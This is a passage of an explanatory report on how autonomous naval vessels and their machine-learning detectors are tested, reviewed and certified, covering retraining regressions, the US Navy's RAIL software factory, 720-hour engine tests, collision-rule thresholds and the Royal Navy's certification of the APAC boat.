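The retraining has solved the problem with the gulls, but the autonomous boat now runs down wooden boats. The detector uses the same weights for every object, so the developer can't adjust them for gulls alone. In ordinary software, a programmer could add a separate rule for gulls. A real network has far more weights than the detector in this example and can often learn to distinguish gulls from wooden boats, but a reviewer can't tell from the size of the change which answers it has altered.

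Engineers can check whether an update causes new misses by running both versions on the same recorded encounters and examining every case where the results differ. If the old detector found the fishing boat in 10,000 independent recordings and the new one does too, they can claim with 95% confidence that the update causes new misses in fewer than about three in 10,000 such encounters. This is much quicker than repeating 150 nights of trials.

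If the new detector makes the boat turn earlier than it did in the recording, the camera's next picture will differ from the recorded one, so engineers also need simulations and some live trials. If they keep using the same recordings, they may gradually fit the model to those recordings.

### What triggers another review?

The Department of Defense wants programmes to assess every design change, technology refresh and upgrade for safety, and to scrutinise more critical parts more closely. The US Navy's system safety policy, in a copy archived in 2009, also covered modifications to existing systems and software. Product improvements can send a weapon back to the WSESRB for review, and substantial changes can send an autonomous weapon back to the senior officials.

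It is unclear how these rules apply when retraining changes only a file of weights. A programme might call this a data update, while a reviewer might call it a new detector. The distinction matters even more for counter-drone weapons, because a September 2026 memo forbids repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk. As the gull example shows, developers can't know whether retraining has created new risk until they test the retrained system.

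A system may also need another review when its software hasn't changed. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself 40 seconds into flight because of a module reused from Ariane 4. The module, which the rocket didn't need after launch, failed when storing a number in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767, and the error made the computer swing the engine nozzles too far. The Department of Defense uses this case to warn that a component proven safe in one system can't be assumed safe in another.

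Changes in human control can also require a new analysis. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the Navy approved the patrol boat's target recogniser on the assumption that an operator would confirm each target, replacing confirmation with monitoring would require a new analysis.

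### The Navy's software factory

The Navy planned to deliver frequent updates through the Rapid Autonomy Integration Lab (RAIL). The lab began as a pilot in 2020, according to USNI News' *Navy Autonomy Lab Would Test, Integrate Software Advances to Bring More Capability* (2020). Companies would bring their code to RAIL, and engineers would combine it into a common baseline that the Navy could test, certify and install on its vessels. Breaking Defense reported that RAIL would be mostly a cloud-based network rather than a building.

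Seapower's *Navy Implements New Process to Standardize Development of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* lists six phases:

| Phase | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Software factory | Rapidly develop, test and certify autonomous functions |
| 2. DevSecOps | Provide automated tools and standards for secure development and deployment |
| 3. Peer groups | Identify gaps, requirements and performance measures |
| 4. Common Control | Standardise how operators plan for and control different vehicles |
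| 5. Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture | Standardise the interfaces between pieces of software |
| 6. Data | Make data available for developing AI and autonomy |

Certification falls in the first phase, but the peer groups don't set performance measures until the third, so the phases are probably parts of one process rather than consecutive steps. An earlier briefing, PEO USC's *Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture*, puts the peer groups first. In that version, the lab's work includes simulation, tests with real hardware and trials in the water.

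It is also unclear how much safety evidence the certification would require. According to HigherGov, a contracts database, the contractor managing the baseline would help check outside code against the interface standards, RAIL's specifications, design guidance and cybersecurity guidelines. Code could meet all the interface and security rules and still fail to detect wooden boats. RAIL's certification therefore wouldn't replace a WSESRB review, though its test records could make that review quicker.

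A shared baseline could deliver a safety fix to many vessels at once, but it could also spread a fault to all of them. An update that worked on the patrol boat, which stops in 150 metres, might cause a larger vessel that needs 600 metres to begin stopping too late.

### What became of RAIL?

The Navy expected to hire the baseline manager by summer 2023, according to ExecutiveGov, but it didn't award the contract until February 2024. Inside Defense reported that the contract went to SOLUTE, a subsidiary of Sigma Defense, and could be worth $59 million by 2029. HigherGov's entry for the contract, *N0002424C6301*, shows that the Navy had committed only $6.3 million by August 2025 and that the latest recorded option ran to February 2026. Sigma Defense's *ABM Contract Brief* (2025) still described RAIL as the Navy's software factory, but RAIL's status since then is uncertain.

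The organisation around RAIL has changed several times. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that as of March 2025 the Navy still largely bought autonomous systems platform by platform and had not made the changes it proposed in 2021. Later in 2025, the Navy moved this buying under a single portfolio executive. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) doesn't mention RAIL, but it is a public summary of a classified report that may mention it.

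In 2026, the new executive asked companies for "technically mature" medium-sized vessels (Shephard Media, *US Navy to acquire and test uncrewed surface vessel prototypes*). At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator said that the move towards an unmanned "marketplace" had made companies worry that the Navy was changing direction again. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that the defence secretary then ordered a Pentagon-level manager for unmanned systems. By December, officials were working to deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

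If the Navy buys finished vessels that run the builders' own software, the builders will probably write the updates too. Reviewers will then need contracts that give them the old model, the new model and the test data.

### Monitoring in service

A frozen model can become less reliable when the conditions around it change. Suppose the patrol boat moves to a coast where its detector misses one fishing boat in 100 instead of one in 1,000. At 20 encounters a night, it would miss one about every five nights. It would still have a 24% chance of missing none in the first week (0.99<sup>140</sup>), so a week without misses would be poor evidence that the detector was still reliable.

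The Navy also can't count the boats the detector misses unless something else detects them. Better early signs might be how often the radar picks up something the detector hasn't, or how often the safety monitor stops the autonomous boat. Engineers could compare these rates with the ones from testing.

The Department of Defense suggests setting confidence limits for a model and referring any decision that falls outside them to a person. This helps when the model's confidence is low, but it doesn't catch high-confidence errors, such as labelling a wooden boat as a wave. The Department also wants operators to know when they are using a system in conditions it wasn't designed for. Programme offices should keep paying for safety work after fielding and take part in investigations of serious mishaps.

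Once a system is in service, programmes generally deal with safety problems by changing procedures. The Department considers this a last resort because it often makes the system less useful. For example, the Navy could ban the patrol boat from fishing grounds at night, but the boat may need to patrol those waters.

### Withdrawing autonomy

Flexible autonomy is the ability to turn autonomous functions on or off after deployment without reprogramming the system. Commanders can allow more autonomy as evidence grows and quickly withdraw it when they lose confidence. If the detector's results conflicted with the radar's three times as often as before, the Navy could stop the detector from controlling the rudder and use it only to advise an operator.

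The Department of Defense wants programmes to assess the safety functions in every combination of settings. Eight functions with separate switches have 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations, while three groups of functions, each with one switch, have only eight. In one of the Department's examples, removing a drone's remote-control function also removes the check on all its incoming messages, so a corrupted message gets through and makes the drone fail.

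Some functions shouldn't have an ordinary off switch. The Department allows programmes to restrict control of functions that exist specifically to reduce risk, such as the patrol boat's collision monitor. The Navy also needs people ready to take over when it withdraws a function. If it lost confidence in the detector on 20 boats at once, one operator couldn't steer them all, and the Navy might have to bring most of them home.

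### Could reviewers approve future updates in advance?

Civil regulators already approve some changes to medical devices in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need the usual review.

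A plan for the patrol boat might let the developer retrain the detector on new pictures of small craft. Each new version would have to find wooden boats at least as well as the last one, on test data the developer hadn't seen, and then pass a set number of live encounters. The plan would not cover a new camera, a higher top speed, or any connection to the gun. The WSESRB's software panel could review the plan once and spend its limited time on changes the plan doesn't cover.

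The pass marks would need to account for repeated attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the developer submits 20 inadequate versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). The plan should therefore limit repeat attempts and require fresh test data.

Other parts of the scheme would be harder to copy. The FDA has legal power over what a manufacturer may sell, while the WSESRB can object but can't stop an official from accepting the risk. Doctors can often check a device's result later with another test, but the Navy may never learn that one of its boats passed close to a fisherman the system hadn't detected. Unlike a disease, an enemy would also study the system's weaknesses. If attackers began using wooden boats, for example, the Navy might urgently need an update that the plan didn't cover.

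## How is an uncrewed vessel cleared to go to sea?

The US Navy clears an uncrewed vessel through several separate checks. The engines must run for 720 hours with nobody touching them, a requirement Congress set in 2021. The navigation system must obey the international collision regulations, but in 2022 the Navy had no approved way to certify that software could do this without a captain. Sea trials show whether the vessel can do its military task. A vessel can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. If it carries weapons, a safety board reviews them separately.

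Crewed ships go through a more settled process. The builder first demonstrates the ship at sea, then the Navy runs its own acceptance trials, and finally a training group certifies the crew. *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance* (Costello and Xu, 2023) describes the trials as largely objective tests, such as holding 32 knots for five minutes, and the crew's certification as dependent on senior officers' judgement. An uncrewed vessel has no crew aboard whose competence the Navy can judge in this way.

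### Thirty days without a mechanic

An uncrewed vessel has no engineers aboard to change filters, fix leaks or restart pumps, so one blocked fuel filter in mid-ocean could end the voyage. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2025) lists the reliability of propulsion machinery on ocean crossings and the maturity of autonomy among the issues Congress has raised about these vessels.

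The 2021 defence act directed the Navy to complete a 720-hour test before it began developing large uncrewed surface vessels, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). The test requires 30 days of continuous running, during which nobody may intervene, repair anything or do routine maintenance. After the first generator test, NAVSEA reported that the testing also included 100 hours of preliminary running.

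Six teams of shipbuilders and engine companies passed, using Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU diesels. The first finished in December 2023, and the Navy announced the last success on 18 December 2024. In that last test, a contractor ran an MTU engine for the shipbuilder Austal USA at a truck company's site in Utah. The testing took 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September, although 820 hours is only about 34 days. NAVSEA doesn't explain the difference, and a reviewer would want to know whether the engine ever stopped and the count had to restart.

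One clean run is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an engine fails at random, with an average of m hours between failures, its chance of getting through the test is e<sup>−720/m</sup>. That chance is 5% when m is about 240 hours, so an engine that broke down every ten days on average would still pass one time in 20. Repeated runs would show more:

| Claim, with 95% confidence: the engine's chance of completing 30 days is at least | Clean runs needed |
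|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |

On a single test stand, 29 runs would take almost two and a half years. The Navy relies on service records as well as the test. Diesels of these families have long been used at sea, and their records are better evidence of average reliability than a single run. But those records mostly come from ships with engineers aboard, so the test adds evidence about how the engines run unattended.

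### The engines certified in 2026

In September 2026, Rolls-Royce announced that the Navy had certified two families of its MTU engines for autonomous vessels. Its press release, published as Naval News' *US Navy Certifies Rolls-Royce mtu Engines for Autonomous Ships* (2026), gives a different basis for each:

| Engine family | Evidence | Certified propulsion power |
|---|---|---|
| Series 4000 | Two 720-hour tests | Up to 4,300 kW |
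| Series 2000 | Component tests and thousands of hours in the field | Up to 1,939 kW |

The Series 4000 comes with 8, 12, 16 or 20 cylinders. The two tests were probably the ones in the Navy's 2024 list, which used an 8-cylinder and a 20-cylinder version. If so, the Navy accepted the sizes in between because they were similar to the tested engines, which is reasonable for machines that share most of their parts.

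The case for the Series 2000 engine depends on how long it has run in the field without servicing. PortNews reports that Sea Hunter, an autonomous vessel the Navy deployed in 2026, has two of these engines and has logged tens of thousands of operational hours since 2016. If engineers serviced the engines every few days, those hours would be weak evidence that they can run unattended for 30 days. Rolls-Royce doesn't give the length of the longest unattended run.

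Congress has also been revising the test requirements for uncrewed vessels. President Trump signed the 2026 defence act on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Shortly before, TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* quoted a clause in the compromise draft that would require contracts for medium and large uncrewed vessels to include "an operational demonstration of not less than 720 continuous hours without preventative maintenance" or repair of key systems. Under the clause, the Navy could not accept delivery until the demonstration succeeded. The 2021 act, as the Navy describes it, required testing before development. The draft would make the demonstration a condition of each contract, which would tie the evidence more closely to the vessels the Navy receives.

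Rolls-Royce cites both acts as the source of the requirement, which suggests that the 2026 act kept it in some form. Legislators have tried to make the requirement easier to meet. A committee summary in Seapower describes changes to the certification rules meant to let more companies take part, and the House Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 has a section modifying the test programme for engineering plants.

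### What a perfect engine leaves out

The tests took place on land, where an engine doesn't roll, take in salt air or draw fuel from a tank stirred by waves. Blue Water, a company that builds autonomous ships, uses this contrast to promote its propulsion system. In Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026), it claims more than 1,000 hours at sea, with equipment for cleaning fuel, generating electricity and sensing its surroundings. The company doesn't say there whether those hours were continuous or free of maintenance, so they don't replace the 720-hour test. It also expects uncrewed ships to stay at sea for months, well beyond the Navy test's 30 days.

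The steering cable that failed and sent an uncrewed boat round in circles was also not part of an engine. A 720-hour run does not test how a vessel responds when something breaks or whether it detects a fishing boat ahead.

Another part of the 2021 act does cover navigation. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), the Navy must send Congress a technical risk assessment and a certification at least 30 days before it uses research funds to buy a large or medium uncrewed vessel. The certification covers the critical subsystems, including the main engines, autonomous navigation and "contact avoidance". Each subsystem must have worked in a form representative of the vessel, and must either meet the Department's performance thresholds or have a plan for meeting them later.

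That last alternative makes the condition much looser than the engine test, because navigation software that misses its threshold can still go ahead if there is a plan to improve it, whereas an engine that stops after 500 hours has failed. The section also sets no threshold of its own, such as a minimum distance from other ships.

### Why the collision regulations resist a pass mark

All vessels in international waters, including naval ones, must follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGS. Many of the 41 rules use words that take judgement to interpret. An officer with years at sea can usually tell what the rules require, but a test engineer has a harder time.

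Suppose the patrol boat is heading north at 20 knots on a clear day. A cargo ship is 10 nautical miles away, off the starboard bow, heading west at 15 knots. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 24 minutes. This is a crossing situation, in which the vessel with the other on its starboard side must give way. The patrol boat must therefore take "early and substantial" action and, if circumstances permit, avoid crossing ahead of the ship.

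A turn to starboard takes the boat behind the ship. The table shows how close they come, assuming that the boat turns instantly and the ship holds its course:

| Boat turns by | At 10 miles | At 5 miles | At 2 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.1 miles | 0.5 miles | 0.2 miles |
| 30° | 3.2 miles | 1.6 miles | 0.6 miles |
| 60° | 5.9 miles | 2.9 miles | 1.2 miles |

All nine turns avoid a collision. The regulations don't specify which of them are early and substantial enough, so a tester has to choose a numerical threshold.

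Costello and Xu chose the 3-2-1 rule, which cautious Navy captains already use. Under this rule, another ship needs no response if its closest approach will be more than three nautical miles off the bow, two off the beam (the side) or one off the stern. In this crossing, the closest approach is nearer to the boat's beam than its bow, so the two-mile limit applies and three of the nine turns pass. A tester who set the limit at one mile would pass six, and could claim to be applying the same law.

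If the cargo ship came from the port side instead, the patrol boat would have to hold its course and speed while the ship gave way. The boat may manoeuvre if the ship doesn't take proper action, and must do so once a collision is close. Costello and Xu let the boat act from five miles, which leaves 12 minutes in this example. A scoring system that simply favoured early turns would reward breaking the rules, and could lead both vessels to turn at once, causing the confusion the rules exist to prevent.

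The boat must also identify the type of vessel it meets. A power-driven vessel gives way to one engaged in commercial fishing, whichever side it is on. Misclassifying a trawler as a ferry can therefore lead the boat to break the rules, though the error may not matter when it is simply steering around an obstacle. If a trawler with its nets out approached from the port side, the boat would have to give way, but if the detector classified the trawler as a ferry, the boat would hold its course. Ships show their status with lights and shapes, and many also broadcast it by radio. The Navy's crewed ships don't rely on the broadcasts alone, because the status is typed in by hand and can be wrong.

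### Certifying one of a captain's tasks

In naval aviation, a flight clearance permits an aircraft to fly within stated limits before anyone has answered every question about it. Costello and Xu, who had studied how to certify autonomy in naval aircraft, extended that work to a vessel with nobody aboard or supervising from shore.

Their "clearance envelope" is the set of conditions in which officials would let the software act for itself. While no other ship poses a threat, the software may choose its course freely, even unpredictably, for example to save fuel. Once another ship's predicted path breaks the 3-2-1 rule, the software must follow a fixed procedure. Reviewers can examine that procedure closely and worry less about the route planner, much as they would with a run-time monitor.

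A captain does far more than avoid collisions. Before taking command, a US Navy officer has usually served for about 15 years, spent at least 60 months assigned to ships and satisfied an oral board. Costello and Xu took one task out of that job, avoiding a single other ship on an ocean crossing, away from land and shallow water. They worked through it in five steps:

1. They broke the task down into requirements, using the regulations, interviews with senior officers and observations aboard a Navy ship during a seven-month deployment.
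2. They wrote a specification with 12 states, from first detecting another ship to the point where it no longer matters, and listed the events that move the vessel from one state to the next.
3. They checked in a table that every listed situation led to an outcome and that no situation led to two.
4. They turned the specification into a flow chart that programmers could code.
5. They tried the flow chart on exam questions and a real accident.

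The ten exam questions came from the school that trains the Navy's surface officers. One asks which vessel must hold its course when a motor vessel meets a sailing vessel. Costello and Xu worked through the flow chart by hand and got all ten right. If the questions were a random sample, ten correct answers would show, with 95% confidence, only that the flow chart gets fewer than about 26% of such questions wrong. Officers who stand watch on the bridge take a rules exam every month, but these questions are a small part of how the Navy judges people, and nobody gets command of a ship on exam results alone.

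The accident was the collision between the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal on 17 June 2017, which killed seven sailors. The destroyer was required to give way. Its crew detected the other ship 12 miles away but tried to turn only about 20 seconds before impact. Applying the flow chart would have shown that the destroyer had to give way and should turn. With the ships closing at just over 30 knots, it would have had more than 20 minutes to do so.

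Costello and Xu conclude that their procedure would have prevented the collision. It probably would have, if the software had tracked the container ship correctly, because the crew failed to act and the software would have acted automatically. But they traced the encounter through a diagram and didn't simulate how either ship would have moved. Their procedure is also for ocean crossings where land isn't a factor, and the collision happened in a bay off the Japanese coast, according to the official accident report they cite.

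The procedure's larger limits come from its assumptions, which are that there are only two ships, visibility is good and the sensors are always accurate. A third ship could make the procedure impossible to follow, for example if turning away from one vessel meant turning towards another. If the patrol boat's detector misses a wooden boat, the procedure never starts. Costello and Xu say that their checks don't amount to formal verification, and that simulation, a test plan and trials on a real vessel would have to come next. They offer the work as evidence that officials could use, but the Navy hasn't necessarily adopted it.

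Even so, the method makes review easier. A captain's judgement about "early" action is hard to inspect, but a reviewer can challenge a five-mile threshold and ask for test results at distances on either side of it.

### What civil rules add

Civil bodies face the same problem with merchant vessels, and three of them published documents on it between October 2025 and December 2026. None of these documents automatically binds a navy.

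| Document | Status | What it covers | How it could reach a naval vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, May 2026 | Not mandatory | Autonomous merchant ships | A navy would have to adopt it |
| American Bureau of Shipping's requirements, December 2026 | Conditions for the bureau's approval | Uncrewed vessels under 500 gross tons | Government vessels can use them, and a contract could require them |
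| Bureau Veritas' guidance, October 2025 | Recommendations | Machine learning systems | A navy or its builder would have to choose to follow it |

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. Its main safety convention exempts warships, so even a mandatory version of the code might not apply to them. The collision regulations matter more to a naval reviewer because they do not exempt warships.

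The requirements set by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society, come closest to naval needs. *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2026) reports that they apply to commercial and government vessels that normally operate with nobody aboard. They cover the hull, machinery, autonomous and remote-control functions, and safe fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels shorter than 24 metres can choose between full classification and certification by an independent third party. ABS states goals and lets builders show how they meet them, which suits a field where designs vary widely. But a goal such as avoiding other vessels safely would still need a numerical threshold before anyone could test it.

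The size limit will exclude some naval vessels. The Navy used to define medium vessels as displacing less than 500 tons and large ones as displacing 1,000 to 2,000 tons. Displacement is a weight and gross tonnage measures internal volume, so the figures don't match exactly, but many of the large vessels would probably exceed the limit.

*Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), published by the French classification society Bureau Veritas, calls for 18 kinds of document, from a description of the system's operating limits to plans for monitoring it in service. It uses the example of an autonomous navigation system that may operate only when visibility exceeds two nautical miles, the sensors supply at least 90% of their data and there is a live connection to shore. If a camera fails, the system switches to a simpler model and the vessel slows down. If several sensors fail, a person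 takes over.

Limits like these would help a reviewer of the patrol boat because each one is measurable. The example fits naval use badly in other ways. Operators should be able to halt or override the system at any time, and the list of foreseeable misuses includes running it "as fully autonomous without human supervision". But a naval vessel is meant to run that way when an enemy jams its radio. The guidance also excludes the integration of a learned component into a larger system, so a reviewer couldn't use it to judge whether the detector, the radar and the rudder work safely together.

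Defense One (2026) reports that a US House bill would make the Navy certify that the drone boats it buys can function when communications, or positioning and timing signals, are degraded or unavailable. The civil example avoids these conditions. Certification would at least require someone to vouch for this ability, but a boat that functions without a radio link could still come too close to a fishing boat.

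### The 2026 trials at sea

The Navy is using trials to choose among finished designs. In June 2026, it selected ROMULUS, a vessel from the shipbuilder HII, for the at-sea testing phase of its medium uncrewed vessel programme. Wylie (2026), in *Autonomous Surface Vessel Advances to At-Sea Testing & Evaluation*, lists missions ranging from surveillance and mine clearance to strike. HII says it will demonstrate the vessel's "maturity, reliability, and operational effectiveness". Wylie gives no safety criteria, such as how far the vessel must stay from other traffic or how often a person may take over before the vessel fails the test.

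Unlike separate tests, trials in open water can test the engines in real waves, the software among real ships, and the shore crew's ability to carry out a mission, all at the same time. But a competition has a different purpose from a safety review, and the Navy can learn which vessel is best without learning whether it is safe enough. Each company also has a reason to present its interventions as minor.

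The 2021 act also bars the Navy from fitting offensive weapons to a medium or large uncrewed vessel until 30 days after the defence secretary has certified to Congress that the vessel will comply with the law of war and is the most suitable surface vessel for the job. The Navy merged its two programmes under a new name in 2025 and was using the "medium" label again in 2026, so it isn't entirely clear which of its vessels the restriction covers.

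The route also affects how much a trial can show. The Navy plans ocean voyages to avoid traffic, which is safer but produces few encounters. If a vessel crossed an ocean and met ten ships, a perfect record would be about as much evidence as the ten exam questions were. Thirty nights in busier waters, at 20 encounters a night, would produce 600. If there were no failures, that would support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 200, provided the encounters were independent and resembled those in service.

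Most of the 600 would probably be easy, with the other ship passing well clear. A reviewer would learn more from staged crossings in which a crewed boat approached from each side, failed to give way when it should have, or arrived at the same time as another boat. It would be useful to record how far away the vessel was when it first acted, how close the two came, and whether anyone ashore had to take control.

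## What did the Royal Navy learn from certifying an autonomous boat?

In October 2023, Britain's Naval Authority certified a small boat called APAC to operate in limited areas with nobody aboard. The naval team that applied found that it hadn't been settled who must show that such a boat won't harm other people at sea, or how much evidence is enough. The Naval Authority has since published clearer routes to approval, and by June 2025 it had certified more than 50 boats to the same degree of autonomy.

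### Two halves of a safety argument

The Ministry of Defence divides the safety argument for a vessel between two organisations. The platform authority, which looks after the vessel's design and technical support, argues that the vessel is safe to operate, and the Royal Navy argues that its people will operate it safely.

The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03* (2025) defines both terms. A vessel is "safe to operate" if it is safe within its operating envelope, the limits that engineers have calculated for it. For the Navy's half, an accountable official judges whether a particular activity is safe, considering training, people, equipment and everything else together.

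The Naval Authority, which is independent of the operators, certifies the vessel. The Navy's sea training organisation assesses the crew, and the regulator audits the organisations that run the vessels.

The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DMR Regulation Compliance Matrix* (2025) summarises the binding rules. Nobody may operate a vessel without the certificates its planned activity requires. The people accountable for the vessel must maintain a safety case that covers software and cyber security. They must also keep the vessel within its envelope unless a defence task in exceptional circumstances requires otherwise. The current edition of the rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the regulator's *Issue of New DSA02 DMR Regulations 2026 Edition* (2025).

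This division works well while there is a crew. On a crewed patrol boat, the platform authority would show that the rudder responds, and the Navy would show that the coxswain, the sailor at the helm, can spot a fishing boat and steer around it. If software replaces the coxswain, spotting and steering become functions of the equipment, so they seem to belong to the platform authority. The platform authority can improve the software, but how often it misses a fishing boat also depends on where the patrol boat operates, which only the Navy decides. If the software misses one fishing boat in 1,000, it will miss one about every 50 nights in waters with 20 encounters a night, and about every 83 years on a range with one encounter a month.

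### How APAC got its certificate

In *Certifying for Operate Safely*, Baker and Balfour describe the case from the applicant's side. Baker worked for the ministry's equipment organisation and Balfour for NavyX, the Royal Navy's experimentation team. The Navy had asked NavyX to certify and experiment with APAC, a standard Pacific 24 boat with an added autonomy package.

The certificate uses the International Maritime Organization's four degrees of autonomy:

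| Degree | Who controls the vessel? | Is there a crew aboard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with some automated functions | Yes |
| 2 | People elsewhere, though the crew can take over | Yes |
| 3 | People elsewhere | No |
| 4 | The vessel's own software | Not specified |

APAC's certificate was for Degree 3, which means remote control. NavyX could use the boat to experiment with autonomy, but it wasn't certified to act without a human controller.

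The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) sets out the stages of the process, which Baker and Balfour don't. The guide is advisory, and this version is later than APAC's certificate, though the first version dates from 2021. The project team first works out what it needs and talks to the regulator. A committee then decides whether the craft is a vessel or a piece of equipment, and which certificates it needs. The committee considers the craft's size, speed, role and payload, where it will operate, and whom it might meet. Finally, the team applies to the Naval Authority. Craft with more autonomy, or farther from their operators, need more evidence.

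For APAC and boats like it, the evidence included:

- a concept of use, which states what the boat will do and what it won't
- operating procedures and a crewing policy
- a hazard log
- a civil workboat certificate for basics such as structure and stability, and a Lloyd's Register certificate for the uncrewed systems
- a safety case report, including how the boat resists intruders and how operators could make it harmless if they couldn't regain control from one
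- demonstrations at sea in front of the regulators

The hazard log links each hazard to its causes and to the accidents that might result. For example, a broken radio link could leave the boat moving with nobody in control, which could lead to a collision.

The certificate allowed APAC to operate at Degree 3 only in a defined area and only for experiments with autonomous systems. An emergency stop switched off the automation if the link failed or the operator ordered it, a safeguard better suited to a controlled range than to a shipping lane.

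### What proved hard

The hazard log showed the problem with dividing responsibility. With nobody aboard, a collision can injure only people on other vessels. The Navy's side had handled this risk at Degrees 1 and 2, but at Degree 3 the certifiers asked the platform authority to make the safety argument. Baker and Balfour objected that a design team can supply a reliable emergency stop but can't keep other people out of the area. They pointed to the rules for military drones, which make the operators responsible for managing the danger to uninvolved people.

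Operators and harbour authorities have ways to control that danger. For example, King's Harbour Master Plymouth's *Unmanned Marine Systems* (2025) requires all uncrewed craft in the naval port to register and follow set rules, under a policy that also designates areas for trials.

The regulators watching the demonstrations had no specific criteria for deciding that APAC was safe, although NavyX had success criteria for its own trial. The Lloyd's Register certificate was also of little help, because it covered basic functions, such as whether the boat started and stopped on command, but not its stopping distance or how far away it could identify an object. Cyber security was another difficulty, because naval architects and marine engineers usually prepare these applications and may know little about it.

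Human supervision brought its own risks. The boat was meant to keep people out of danger, but at Degree 2 the procedures required two people aboard, one to press the emergency stop and another in case the first fell overboard or got hurt. Baker and Balfour also cite research suggesting that supervisors can become complacent and lose practical skill, which would make them less useful in an emergency.

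### Did APAC face a higher standard than a crewed boat?

Baker and Balfour suspect that it did, because the certifiers didn't trust the technology. They contrast APAC's narrow permission with a Type 23 frigate's, which allows it to carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots, in seas up to the highest rating, on military operations in general.

A frigate is a poor comparison for a small experimental boat because the frigate's large crew can respond to unexpected events. A crewed Pacific 24 would be a fairer comparison, but Baker and Balfour don't give the time, cost or number of trials needed to certify either the crewed or the autonomous version.

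The Defence Maritime Regulator officially applies the same standard to uncrewed vessels, asking them to meet the intent of each rule at least as well as a conventional crewed vessel would. But an uncrewed vessel can still need more evidence, because a coxswain brings qualifications and experience that nobody has to reproduce for each new boat, while a new software package has neither. It's reasonable to ask for more evidence to fill that gap, but much less so without saying how much is needed.

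Baker and Balfour recommend that the platform authority continue to argue that the vessel is safe to operate, and show that it behaves predictably when nobody is directly controlling it. It should also give operators enough information to control the boat safely, or enough protection if the boat runs away. The Navy should remain responsible for the risk to other people. Certifiers should set minimum benchmarks by size and purpose, including separation and identification distances, while leaving room for engineering judgement. Simulations could run hundreds or thousands of set trials before the vessel goes to sea, though Baker and Balfour accept that only live trials can expose it to real conditions.

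They also want the Navy to accept a higher risk of losing experimental boats in controlled areas. This would let engineers learn from failures without endangering anyone, as long as the areas really were empty.

APAC was one small experimental boat, operated by remote control in limited areas, so its certification is little help in predicting how approval would go for a large vessel crossing an ocean or a boat that chooses its own course. The account also comes from people who wanted the certificate. The confusion over responsibility probably applies more widely, because it comes from removing the crew, but the cost and difficulty of approval could be very different for another vessel.

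### The certifiers' answer

Bain (2025), a senior Naval Authority official, gave the regulator's side in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*, presented at the Royal Institution of Naval Architects' Warship conference. Bain presents the rules as flexible and urges developers to discuss ideas with regulators early.

His approach starts with a foundation standard for the ordinary vessel and adds "special functions" such as autonomy, so reviewers can concentrate on what is new. The foundation can be the Naval Ship Code, the Naval Boat Code or a civil standard. An international association of navies maintains the naval codes, which set goals and leave the choice of solution open. The Naval Authority accepts them as a means of compliance, so their goals become British certification requirements. A project team can remove a requirement if it explains why.

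The code used as the foundation for certification can limit what a vessel may do later. In Bain's scheme, some boats must use the civil workboat code and can reach Degree 3 at most. Other boats use the Naval Boat Code and can reach Degree 4 if the evidence supports it, as can naval ships under the Naval Ship Code. Charter and auxiliary ships will probably need a crew. Other navies are also writing rules. For example, the Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) issued navigation rules for large uncrewed vessels.

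Bain describes three routes to Degree 4:

| Route | What the applicant relies on | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared range | Distance from other people | No third party within three nautical miles, or a predicted closest approach within set limits; otherwise a person must be able to take control |
| Proven performance | The vessel's ability to detect objects, predict how close they will come, or both | Detection at least as good as that of a person at the helm |
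| Simulation | An independent organisation's report on how the vessel applies the collision regulations | Possible limits on places or situations |

These routes partly address the complaint about missing benchmarks, because three nautical miles is a figure a tester can check. If the patrol boat is travelling at 20 knots and a cargo ship approaches head-on at 15, they will close that distance in about five minutes, which gives an operator some time to take over. But the cleared-range route still depends on somebody noticing the other vessel, and on a working radio link if there is no crew aboard.

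Proven performance is harder to judge, because Bain lets the acceptable closest approach depend on weather, traffic, speed and other factors. Testers could compare the detector with a trained lookout on the same boat. If both missed a wooden hull on a dark night, the detector would match the lookout, but a good coxswain might have slowed down for the poor visibility.

The simulation route allows the most freedom, although Baker and Balfour warn that simulation can't be the final answer. Bain also considers trials important, so the report presumably supplements them. He doesn't say how many vessels have reached Degree 4, or give the number of designs, operating hours and accidents for the 50 boats at Degree 3.

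### Key hazards and software integrity

Key hazard areas are the parts of a vessel's safety that the Naval Authority certifies. The registration committee decides which of them apply. Under the Defence Maritime Regulator's guidance, high-risk and medium-risk craft need this certification. If a project wants to meet a rule in a different way and the change affects a key hazard area, it must agree the change with the Naval Authority.

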